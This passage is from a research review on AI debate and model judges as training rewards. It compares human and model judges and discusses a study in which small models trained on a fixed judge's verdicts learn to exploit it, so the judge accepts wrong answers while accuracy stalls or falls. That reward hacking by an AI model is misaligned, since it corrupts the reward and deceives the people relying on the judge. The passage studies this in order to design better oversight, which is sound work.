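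The same commenter pointed out that macro-F1 can favour a judge that accepts and rejects equally often, even if it is guessing. The researchers replied that plain accuracy was 2.5 to 10.9 points higher in debate for the five pairings whose macro-F1 had improved. The improvement is therefore not just a product of the measure, though it is smaller in accuracy than in macro-F1.

### Choosing a judge that resists training

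None of these studies tested how reliable a judge remains when a model is trained on its verdicts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied this by training two very small models on school mathematics problems with fixed model judges. The setup was ordinary RLAIF with no critic, so the results concern the judge and not debate.

Wang recorded how many answers to new problems the judge accepted in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and judge, and the number rose in all 11. Average accuracy never rose by more than four points in any combination. With the smallest Qwen2.5 judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the judge came to accept virtually every answer. With the largest, accuracy stayed at 33% and the acceptance rate rose from 47% to 58%. Even the largest judge accepted a solution that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

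Wang found that the judges best at separating right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less in the end (correlation −0.69, with a wide interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Kenton and colleagues had suggested that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Wang's results suggest that the judge's own ability matters more, but the two explanations are hard to separate with only 12 combinations. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the model in training, so the study provides little evidence about supervising a stronger system.

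A better judge may limit the damage without making the reward trustworthy. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that neither a larger judge nor a more varied group of judges is enough when checking an answer is harder than finding a plausible one. It recommends that the judge commit to its own answer before considering the model's. This is sensible when the judge can solve the problem, but debate is meant for problems the judge cannot solve. The paper treats debate as a complementary remedy, because an opponent can point out errors to the judge.

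### People or models as judges?

Carro and colleagues conclude that their results support debate with human judges and cast doubt on fully automated training. Google DeepMind's researchers expect models to do most of the judging, because people are too slow to supply the rewards.

The argument for using human judges is that debate is meant for questions the judge cannot already answer. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the model judges scored high largely because of prior knowledge, which they would lack on a new question. The human judges knew less but still improved after hearing both sides, and combining their independent votes appeared to help further. Combining verdicts from copies of a single model helped little. A fixed model judge also has the same weaknesses throughout training, which debaters can learn to exploit. Wang's small models did so within a few dozen training steps under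 most judges.

Defenders of model judges can reply that a useful reward only has to favour right answers over wrong ones. In Carro and colleagues' debates, one side always defended the true statement. Human judges chose that side 57.6% of the time and the false side 42.4%, a difference of about 15 points. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true side 79.0% of the time, a difference of 58 points. On these questions, it would supply a much stronger reward than the human judges, even though debate made it less accurate and made them more accurate. Liu and colleagues also found that people are open to rhetoric. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the proposer got better at mathematics with a model judge, whereas none of the human studies trained a debater.

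The studies differ too much for their results to decide between these positions:

| Study | Task | Judge | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims, assigned sides | People with opinions, models | Judge accuracy |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known facts, assigned sides | Non-experts, models | Change in judge accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | Detective stories, assigned sides | People | Shift towards the side using rhetoric |
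| Elasky and colleagues | Code and puzzles, critic may agree | Weaker models | Macro-F1 |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Competition mathematics, critic rewarded for opposing | Smaller model | Proposer accuracy after training |

The task may matter most. A judge can work through a line of algebra that a debater objects to, but has to choose between two accounts of aviation policy in the 1970s from memory or by which one sounds better. Model judges might therefore provide useful rewards for reasoning they can check and poor ones for facts they do not know. Both groups' results would then be correct, but nobody has tested people and models as judges on both kinds of task with the same debaters.

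Developers can also combine human and model judges by training a model judge on human verdicts, as the 2018 proposal intended and as Arnesen and colleagues did in 2024 for debates about stories. Verdicts that are right 57.6% of the time would be poor training data. Keeping only confident verdicts, or using weighted votes, would give more accurate labels but require more human judgments for each one. None of the studies from 2025 and 2026 trained a judge on human verdicts selected or combined in these ways.
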